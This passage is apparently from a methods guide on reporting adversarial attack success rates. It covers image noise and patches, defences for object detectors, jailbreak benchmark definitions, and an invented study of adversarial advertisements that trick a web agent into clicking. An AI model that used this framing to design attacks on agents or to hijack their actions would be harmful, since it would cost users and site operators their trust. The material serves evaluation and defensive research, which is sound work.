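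Even with patches excluded, the attacks had different budgets. EBAD uses ε to limit the total change, CAA uses it to limit each step, and OSFD produced changes of up to 7 with ε set to 5. Winter and colleagues therefore measured the distortion in the finished images. OSFD had the smallest maximum change of all the attacks tested, but its LPIPS score was 0.19, compared with 0.11 for EBAD at a limit of 10. OSFD therefore looks subtler than EBAD by maximum change but more conspicuous by LPIPS, so a reader needs both the damage and the distortion to compare them.

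Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compare defences against the same patches. They made 94 patches with 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, then placed them on photographs of people in a standard way. They scored detection by average precision, which accounts for both missed people and false alarms, with a maximum of 100. Without a defence, the average score was 30.7. The table gives the three best defences.

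| Defence | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |

The averages are almost equal, but the lowest scores differ by up to 15 points, which matters if the attacker can choose the patch. Tests with fixed patches also don't measure how well a defence works against an attacker who knows about it and designs a patch to defeat it. Zheng and colleagues tested this separately and found that such attacks easily bypassed one defence, SAC, while PAD held up fairly well. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum.

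### What separate tables hide

Separate tables prevent unfair rankings of attacks, but they can make a model look safer than it is. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that resists noise spread over the whole image may be much weaker against changes to a few values, and that existing benchmarks don't cover such sparse changes. A model could therefore lead the L∞ and L2 tables without either table showing this weakness.

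Rankings within a table can also depend on its limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places. When they varied the L∞ limit on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two. They propose scoring each defence over a range of limits, by how far it falls short of the best defence at each one. This avoids choosing a single limit, but it still gives a separate ranking for each norm, and none of the norms restricts the attack to a region.

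Separate tables also don't show how often an attacker who can choose between budgets would succeed. Suppose faint noise in an advertisement fools an agent on 40 of 100 pages, and a visible patch in the same slot also fools it on 40. An advertiser who can use either attack succeeds on 40% of pages if these are the same 40, and on 80% if the two sets don't overlap. The tables would look the same in both cases.

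Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as fooled if any of the attacks works on it, but they intend this for attacks under one threat model. Noise and a patch belong to the same threat model when an advertiser can use either, so the combined count is the right measure of danger, even though ranking the two attacks would be unfair.

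## How should attack success rates be reported?

Readers need to know what the researchers counted in the numerator and denominator of any success rate, whether it covers one attack or several combined. They also need to know what the attacker could change and how much effort went into the search.

### What counts as a success, and out of how many?

An attack's success rate can depend more on how success is defined than on the attack itself. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that try to make language models answer requests they should refuse. One attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when a reply only had to avoid certain refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when another model had to judge the reply specific and convincing. Image attacks on agents raise the same problem, because an agent may describe the attacker's action without carrying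 it out. A report should state whether success means that the agent described the action, chose an element or completed a click.

The denominator also varies. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, define two rates:

untargeted ASR = images that go from right to wrong ÷ images classified correctly at first

targeted ASR = images that receive the attacker's label ÷ all images

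Switching from an untargeted to a targeted attack therefore changes the denominator as well as the goal. In the earlier example, where the classifier is right on 80 of 100 images, a targeted attack that worked on 40 of those 80 and none of the other 20 would score 40% by the second formula, not 50%. A defender can use the rate over all inputs to see how often the attacker gets the chosen result, while the rate over inputs the classifier originally got right isolates what the attack changed. Readers can calculate both rates if a paper publishes the counts.

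### A success rate that barely moves

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, attacked seven classifiers on tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays. When they raised the amplitude limit sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rate of transfer attacks between convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. The success rate of white-box attacks on vision transformers stayed between 99.5% and 100%. They conclude that success is largely independent of the size of the change to the image.

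White-box success rates may level off because 2/255 is already enough to fool an undefended network on almost every image. The flat curve for transfer attacks needs another explanation, which may be that the classifiers also misclassify many unaltered images. Curl and colleagues used classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, without any training on the medical images. A classifier that guesses at random among nine tissue types is wrong 89% of the time even without an attack. They counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success and gave no error rate for unaltered images.

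If *c* is the error rate on unaltered images, *s* is the success rate on images first classified correctly, and wrong answers stay wrong, then

error under attack = c + (1 − c) × s.

If *c* is 75%, an error of 75.5% under attack means that *s* is 2%, and an error of 79.0% means that *s* is 16%. The error rate would then look nearly flat even though success had risen eightfold. The paper doesn't show whether this happened, but one more run with the amplitude set to zero would. Without that run, the result is a reason to check the clean error rate and weak evidence that amplitude doesn't matter.

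### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues wrote their checklist for papers that propose defences, but most of its reporting items apply to attacks as well.

| What to report | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goal (including targeted or untargeted), knowledge and capabilities | Whether two results concern the same attacker |
| Accuracy without an attack | How many errors the attack caused |
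| For a model that can decline to answer, how often it declines clean inputs | Whether the model resists attacks by rejecting ordinary inputs |
| Every attack setting, and how the researchers chose it | Whether they tuned the attack to this model |
| Success with twice as many steps | Whether the search had finished |
| Results from random starting points | Whether the search got stuck near the original image |
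| Success over a range of budgets | Whether the conclusion depends on one limit |
| Results for each image | Which attacks succeed where others fail |
| Code and the trained model | Whether the results hold up when others repeat the test |

They warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest known defences don't.

The checklist has no entry for a region, so a paper on restricted attacks has to add one. The entry should include the region's shape, its position, who chooses that position, and the share of the model's input image that the region covers. If the amplitude limit varies within the region, as it did on the malicious wallpaper, the paper should report both the highest limit and the average.

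A report should also state the scale of the amplitude limit. Curl and colleagues rescaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, but didn't specify whether their limits applied before or after this step. A limit of 2/255 lets pixel values in an 8-bit image change by two brightness levels if it applies before the rescaling, but only one if it applies afterwards. Resizing, compression and rounding can also weaken a change, so a report should list all processing of the image between the attack and the model.

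### Steps, restarts and attempts

A ranking can reverse when attackers get more tries. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on language models and found that one method had a higher success rate than another after five calls to the model (60.5% vs. 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 calls (91.5% vs. 96.0%). Each ranking is correct for an attacker with that number of calls. To show such changes, Dong and colleagues plot success against the number of steps or queries, as well as the usual curve against the perturbation budget.

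The appropriate attack effort depends on what limits the attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, so a white-box test should continue until more steps stop helping. They estimate that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 usually reach that point in under 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. For an attacker who must query someone else's system, the number of queries is part of the threat model, and the paper should justify it.

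The number of steps doesn't reliably measure how much computation an attack uses. Scionis and colleagues instead count every forward and backward pass through the model, including those used in restarts. By this count, PGD with 100 steps and five starting points takes about 1,000 passes per image. Even with a fixed configuration, AutoAttack needed between 192 and 6,691 passes across 13 classifiers under L∞ limits, because it skips images on which it has already succeeded.

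Repeated tries also raise the success rate without making the attack any better. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula for K independent tries that each succeed with probability p:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

A method that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. An advertiser with a copy of the model can make those 90 tries in private and publish only the picture that works. Without a copy, the advertiser may have to show the agent dozens of failed advertisements first, and the website's operator may notice. A report should therefore count restarts on the attacker's own copy separately from attempts on the target.

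### When curves cross

Scionis and colleagues plot accuracy against the perturbation limit, and the curves for two of their CIFAR-10 classifiers cross. The first was trained against L∞ noise, and the second against L1, L2 and L∞ noise together. Under AutoAttack at the standard L2 limit of 0.5, the first had 71.1% accuracy and the second 58.9%, but at larger limits the second was more accurate. Over the whole range of limits, the second scored slightly higher, 60.4 to 59.5, on the scale Scionis and colleagues use to rank defences.

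The curve matters most when nobody has a good reason to choose one limit. If a real attacker is restricted to an L2 change of 0.5, the 12-point lead at that limit is the relevant result, even if the curves cross at 2.0. A score for the whole curve also averages over limits that may not matter equally. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such a score doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small changes or large ones.

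The same method can rank attacks. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues built 576 attacks from interchangeable parts and included computation in the budget. They combined the best results into one curve and ranked each attack by the area between its own curve and the combined one. The rankings depended heavily on the data, the model and the threat model, so an area score doesn't identify one best attack for every purpose.

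If the success-rate curves for regional and whole-image noise at the same amplitude cross by more than chance variation would explain, this suggests a poor search. Curves for two different models can cross even when the searches are good, as can curves for two attacks that can each make changes the other cannot. In those cases, the paper should report the crossing point and which curve is higher on each side.

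### Equal amplitude or equal success

Comparing attacks at the same amplitude can make a weak attack look subtle. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study unrelated to MIRAGE, compared transfer attacks on 1,000 images, first with every attack limited to 16/255 and then with the limits varied so that the attacks had the same success rate. The table shows some of the results, with lower LPIPS scores meaning less visible distortion.

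| Attack | ASR at 16/255 | LPIPS at 16/255 | Limit needed for about 50% ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 0.155 | not reported |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 0.289 | 22/255 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 0.214 | 6/255 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 0.293 | not reported |

At a limit of 16/255, PGD distorts the picture about half as much as OPS but succeeds only a third as often. An attacker who needs a 32% success rate could use OPS with a much lower limit. Dai and colleagues found that the stronger attacks matched PGD's success rate at smaller limits, where they had better image-quality scores than PGD. PGD's apparent advantage came from giving every attack the same limit.

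The success rates need a note saying that each is an average over seven target models and the source model used to compute the attack. If PGD fooled its source model every time, its average on the other seven was only about 22%. On the same assumption, excluding the source model barely changes the figure for OPS, which falls from 96.1% to 95.5%.

How researchers choose their settings also matters. Dai and colleagues introduce a modification that makes existing attacks less visible. For each attack, they chose the value of the modification's main setting that gave the best image quality on the same 1,000 images they used for the final results. Using different images to choose the values would have avoided any advantage from this overlap.

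Researchers can also compare regional and whole-image attacks at equal success rates. They find the amplitude at which each attack succeeds 50% of the time, then compare the visibility or average distortion of the perturbations at those amplitudes. They should repeat this at another success rate, such as 80%, in case the ranking changes. This comparison shows how visible or distorting each attack must be to reach a given success rate, but not which attack a real attacker could carry out.

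### A grid of area and amplitude

A restricted attack has two limits that researchers can vary, so its success rates form a grid instead of a single curve. In this invented example, the regions are nested squares at the centre of the image. The success rates count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

| Share of picture | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | No limit |
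|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 80% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 32% | 62% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| 25% | 18% | 41% | 71% | 92% | 100% |
| 12.5% | 9% | 21% | 46% | 76% | 99% |

The top row covers whole-image noise, the last column covers patch attacks, and the remaining cells cover regional noise. The top right cell is trivial because the attacker can replace the whole image. Each cell's budget includes the budgets of the cells to its left and below it, so the success rate should never fall from left to right or from bottom to top.

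Each step along a diagonal of the grid halves the area and doubles the noise limit. Starting from whole-image noise at 2/255, the success rates are 50%, 62%, 71% and 76%. These would be about the same if every part of the image mattered equally, but they rise, so the middle of the image matters more than average to this classifier. Regions at the edge need their own grid, where success rates would probably fall along the diagonal.

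Reading across each row of the grid gives the limit needed for a given success rate. Whole-image noise reaches 50% at 2/255, while noise in the smallest square, which covers one eighth of the image, reaches it at roughly 9/255. The smaller area therefore needs about 4.5 times the amplitude, not eight times. Whole-image noise at 4/255 succeeds on 80% of images, and noise in the smallest square passes that rate only at some limit above 16/255.

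Researchers can fill in the grid without running a separate experiment for every cell. For each image and region, they can search for the smallest amplitude at which the attack succeeds, as Dong and colleagues do for whole images by repeatedly halving the range of possible limits. The searches for one region supply the results for every amplitude in its row.

### How certain is the difference?

The C&W attack in the experiment by Reddy and Gujral succeeded on 41 of 50 photographs without a mask and on 44 with one, but another 50 photographs could easily have given different counts. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a rate p measured on n images, the Wilson interval is

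(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. It runs from about 69% to 90% for 41 successes, and from 76% to 94% for 44.

One attack can be better than another even if their confidence intervals overlap. Each interval allows for the chance that the sample contained unusually easy or hard photographs, but both attacks were tested on the same ones. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by using only the photographs where one attack succeeded and the other failed. If the attacks were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on any of these photographs.

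The next table applies this to an invented test of 200 photographs with the same two rates. Attack A succeeds on 164 photographs (82%) and attack B on 176 (88%).

| | Nested successes | Scattered successes |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 164 | 140 |
| Only A succeeds | 0 | 24 |
| Only B succeeds | 12 | 36 |
| Neither succeeds | 24 | 0 |
| Chance of so uneven a split if A and B are equal | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 6 |
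| 95% interval for B's lead | 3 to 9 points | −2 to 14 points |

In both columns, the separate intervals overlap, at 76% to 87% for A and 83% to 92% for B. Yet the first column is strong evidence that B is better, and the second is weak evidence. Only the results for each photograph distinguish the two cases, so a paper should publish them or at least the four counts.

With 50 photographs, even a paired test is too weak to establish a three-photograph difference between the attacks. If the regional attack succeeded on every photograph that the whole-image attack did, plus three more, a three-to-none split in either direction would still occur by chance one time in four.

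These calculations assume that the images are independent. Ten tasks on the same website probably succeed or fail together, so treating them as ten separate results makes the interval too narrow. One remedy is the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the test cases at random and recalculates the success rate. He et al. redraw individual requests to obtain intervals for their curves. A study of web pages could instead redraw whole websites. Attacks with random starting points also need several runs, because the interval from one run reflects only the variation from the choice of images.

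### A model report

The invented study of a web agent from the discussion of baselines can serve as an example. This table gives the settings.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Success | The browser records a click on the attacker's advertisement |
| Inputs | 200 tasks, each on a different website |
| Agent without an attack | Completes 168 tasks, clicks the ordinary advertisement on 8 and makes other errors on 24 (clean error rate 16%) |
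| Region | One rectangular slot covering 10% of the screenshot, chosen by the attacker |
| Amplitude | At most 16/255 from the original pixels, on a scale of 0 to 255, after rounding |
| Processing | The agent resizes the screenshot before the model receives it, and the attack includes this step |
| Knowledge | Full access to the model, with the page and request known in advance |
| Effort | 500 steps from one starting point, or 1,000 passes per task, for each noise attack |
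| Convergence | Doubling the steps adds one success for the new algorithm in the slot |

The results table gives the two denominators and a 95% interval for the success rate over all tasks. Its last column compares each attack with the new algorithm in the chosen slot by counting the tasks on which only one of the two succeeded.

| Attack | ASR, all 200 tasks | ASR, 168 tasks first completed | Only this attack / only the new algorithm |
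|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advertisement | 4% (2–8%) | 0% | 0 / 116 |
| PGD in the slot | 55% (48–62%) | 55% | 10 / 24 |
| New algorithm in the slot | 62% (55–68%) | 63% | – |
| Readable text in the slot, no amplitude limit | 70% (63–76%) | 71% | 42 / 26 |
| **Reference ceiling:** new algorithm on the whole screen | 91% (86–94%) | 92% | 62 / 4 |

The last row shows that the whole-screen search missed a successful change on four tasks. Counting these tasks raises the ceiling from 182 successes to 186, or 93%. A grid of area and amplitude and a file of results for every task would accompany the table.

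For any comparison of restricted and whole-image attacks, a short checklist covers the essentials:

- Define success and say how the study judges it.
- Give the counts behind each percentage, including errors without an attack.
- Describe the region's area, shape and position, and who chooses it.
- State the amplitude limit, its scale and any later processing of the image.
- State what the attacker knows, and count steps, restarts and queries.
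- Show success over a range of areas and amplitudes, and mark any crossings.
- Compare visibility at equal success as well as at equal amplitude.
- Give confidence intervals and publish the result for each image.
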